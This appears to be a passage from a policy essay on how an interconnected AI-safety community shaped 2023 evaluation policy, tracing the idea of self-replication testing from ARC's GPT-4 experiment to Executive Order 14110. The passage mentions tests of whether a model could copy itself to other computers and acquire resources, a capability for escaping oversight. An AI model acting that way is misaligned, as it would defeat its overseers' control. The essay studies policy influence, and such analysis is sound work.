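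Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival, have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate how it grows with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads a book on superintelligence and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. When enough people follow careers like hers, the community has members in companies, universities and policy organisations, so it continues to have a say in debates about AI wherever they take place.

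This explains how three apparently separate parties could use the same ideas without anyone coordinating them. An OpenAI employee, a GovAI researcher and a British official might all know the same forum posts and trust the same experts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems to an outsider, because they may share the same mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related point that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

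But Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community works, not how any particular policy came about. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they cannot say whether this one is unusually close-knit. Critics of the technology industry have networks too. Ahmed had worked for one of those critics, the AI Now Institute, according to Princeton CITP, a university centre where she did part of this research.

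In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed went further than the study and called the community's influence on media and policy "extraordinarily effective". She also said she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. If this was common, public records understate the network's size. She compared the community unfavourably with industries such as tobacco, where researchers have to disclose industry funding.

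### From the GPT-4 test to Biden's order

A distinctive idea is easier to trace than support for testing in general. Many people might independently suggest testing whether a chatbot helps with weapons. Far fewer were worried in early 2023 that a model might copy itself to other computers, yet within eight months the idea had moved from an experiment by a small nonprofit to a presidential order:

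| Date in 2023 | Text | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 | ARC's test of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources |
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | Spreading to other computers, as one of nine dangerous abilities |
| July | White House commitments | A promise to consider self-copying in red-team tests |
| October | Executive Order 14110 | A duty to report the results of any red-team tests on self-replication |

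The link between the first two texts is documented, because Shevlane and colleagues cited the GPT-4 test and Christiano worked on both. The link to the July commitments is an inference. OpenAI was among the companies that made them, so the White House could have got the idea from OpenAI without anyone there having read the paper.

The October order's connection to the network, through RAND, is better documented. On 19 September Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's centre for technology and security policy, gave six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee. Cruz claims that all of them reappeared in the order, but his letter cites the two documents without matching the recommendations to particular provisions. In October, Matheny told RAND staff that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".

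People disagree about how much RAND contributed. According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, whereas POLITICO reported that its staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contains the duty to report test results. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes another reply from RAND, that its purpose is to research important subjects and share the results. Cruz is a hostile source, since he also accused the Biden administration of using AI rules to spy on Americans and restrict their speech. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail, which suggests that he had not seen the drafts. RAND was clearly involved, but these sources don't establish that it wrote the words on self-replication.

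RAND also had ties to companies that the order would cover. In September 2023 Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until that November. Open Philanthropy's $10.5 million gift to RAND arrived in October, too late to have paid for Alstott's testimony, but Open Philanthropy had also supported RAND in April.

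### Losses inside the network and support outside it

The network did not get most of what its members asked for. Licensing and a pause both had supporters in the network, but Congress adopted neither. If the network had been powerful enough to choose the outcome, it would presumably have won more than voluntary tests.

Some people think the network's funders deliberately avoided asking for more. In the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter relays a claim by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for one because they could lose influence. The claim is second-hand, and the commenter cites no grant records. It is plausible, though, that people who hoped to work with companies and officials emphasised the proposal those groups were most likely to accept. In that case,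 the network helped promote testing, but which of its proposals succeeded still depended on what companies and governments wanted.

Evaluations also had support far from the network. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI might kill humanity as "preposterous" in October 2023, but Meta took part in both the White House commitments and the Bletchley session. It could accept the policy without sharing the network's fears. China required tests of chatbots for its own reasons, and civil rights concerns shaped the red-teaming event at DEF CON.

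The funders' money also does little to explain the companies' position. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society estimated in the interview with Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Their lobbying covered many subjects besides AI, but companies with such resources could have fought a policy they disliked.

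Testing may also have succeeded because it was easy to use. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits the safety community's influence to practical proposals that officials could add to existing rules, and to evaluations that produce numbers. A study of behaviour, by comparison, may take years and end without a clear recommendation. Both explanations can be true, because a network spreads practical proposals faster than impractical ones.

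Many of the job moves also have an ordinary cause. Only a few companies and groups did frontier AI research, so a government that wanted researchers with that experience had to hire from them, whatever work it planned to give them. A licensing office, for example, would probably have hired Irving, Leung and Christiano too.

### Speed, wording and the choice of dangers

The network best explains how quickly governments acted. The White House commitments came four months after OpenAI described its tests of GPT-4, and Britain's taskforce could call on ARC's evaluation team in its first months. Officials who had to find experts, agree on a list of dangers and invent tests would have needed much longer.

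The network also helps to explain which dangers the evaluations covered. The reporting duty in Biden's order focused more on the dangers the network studied than on discrimination, whose specialists were less prominent among the people who wrote and advised on the agreements on frontier models. Security agencies would probably have added weapons and hacking without the network's help, so the inclusion of self-replication is the clearest sign of its influence.

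President Trump's order of June 2026, which kept testing but left out self-replication, gives a rough idea of what remained without that influence.
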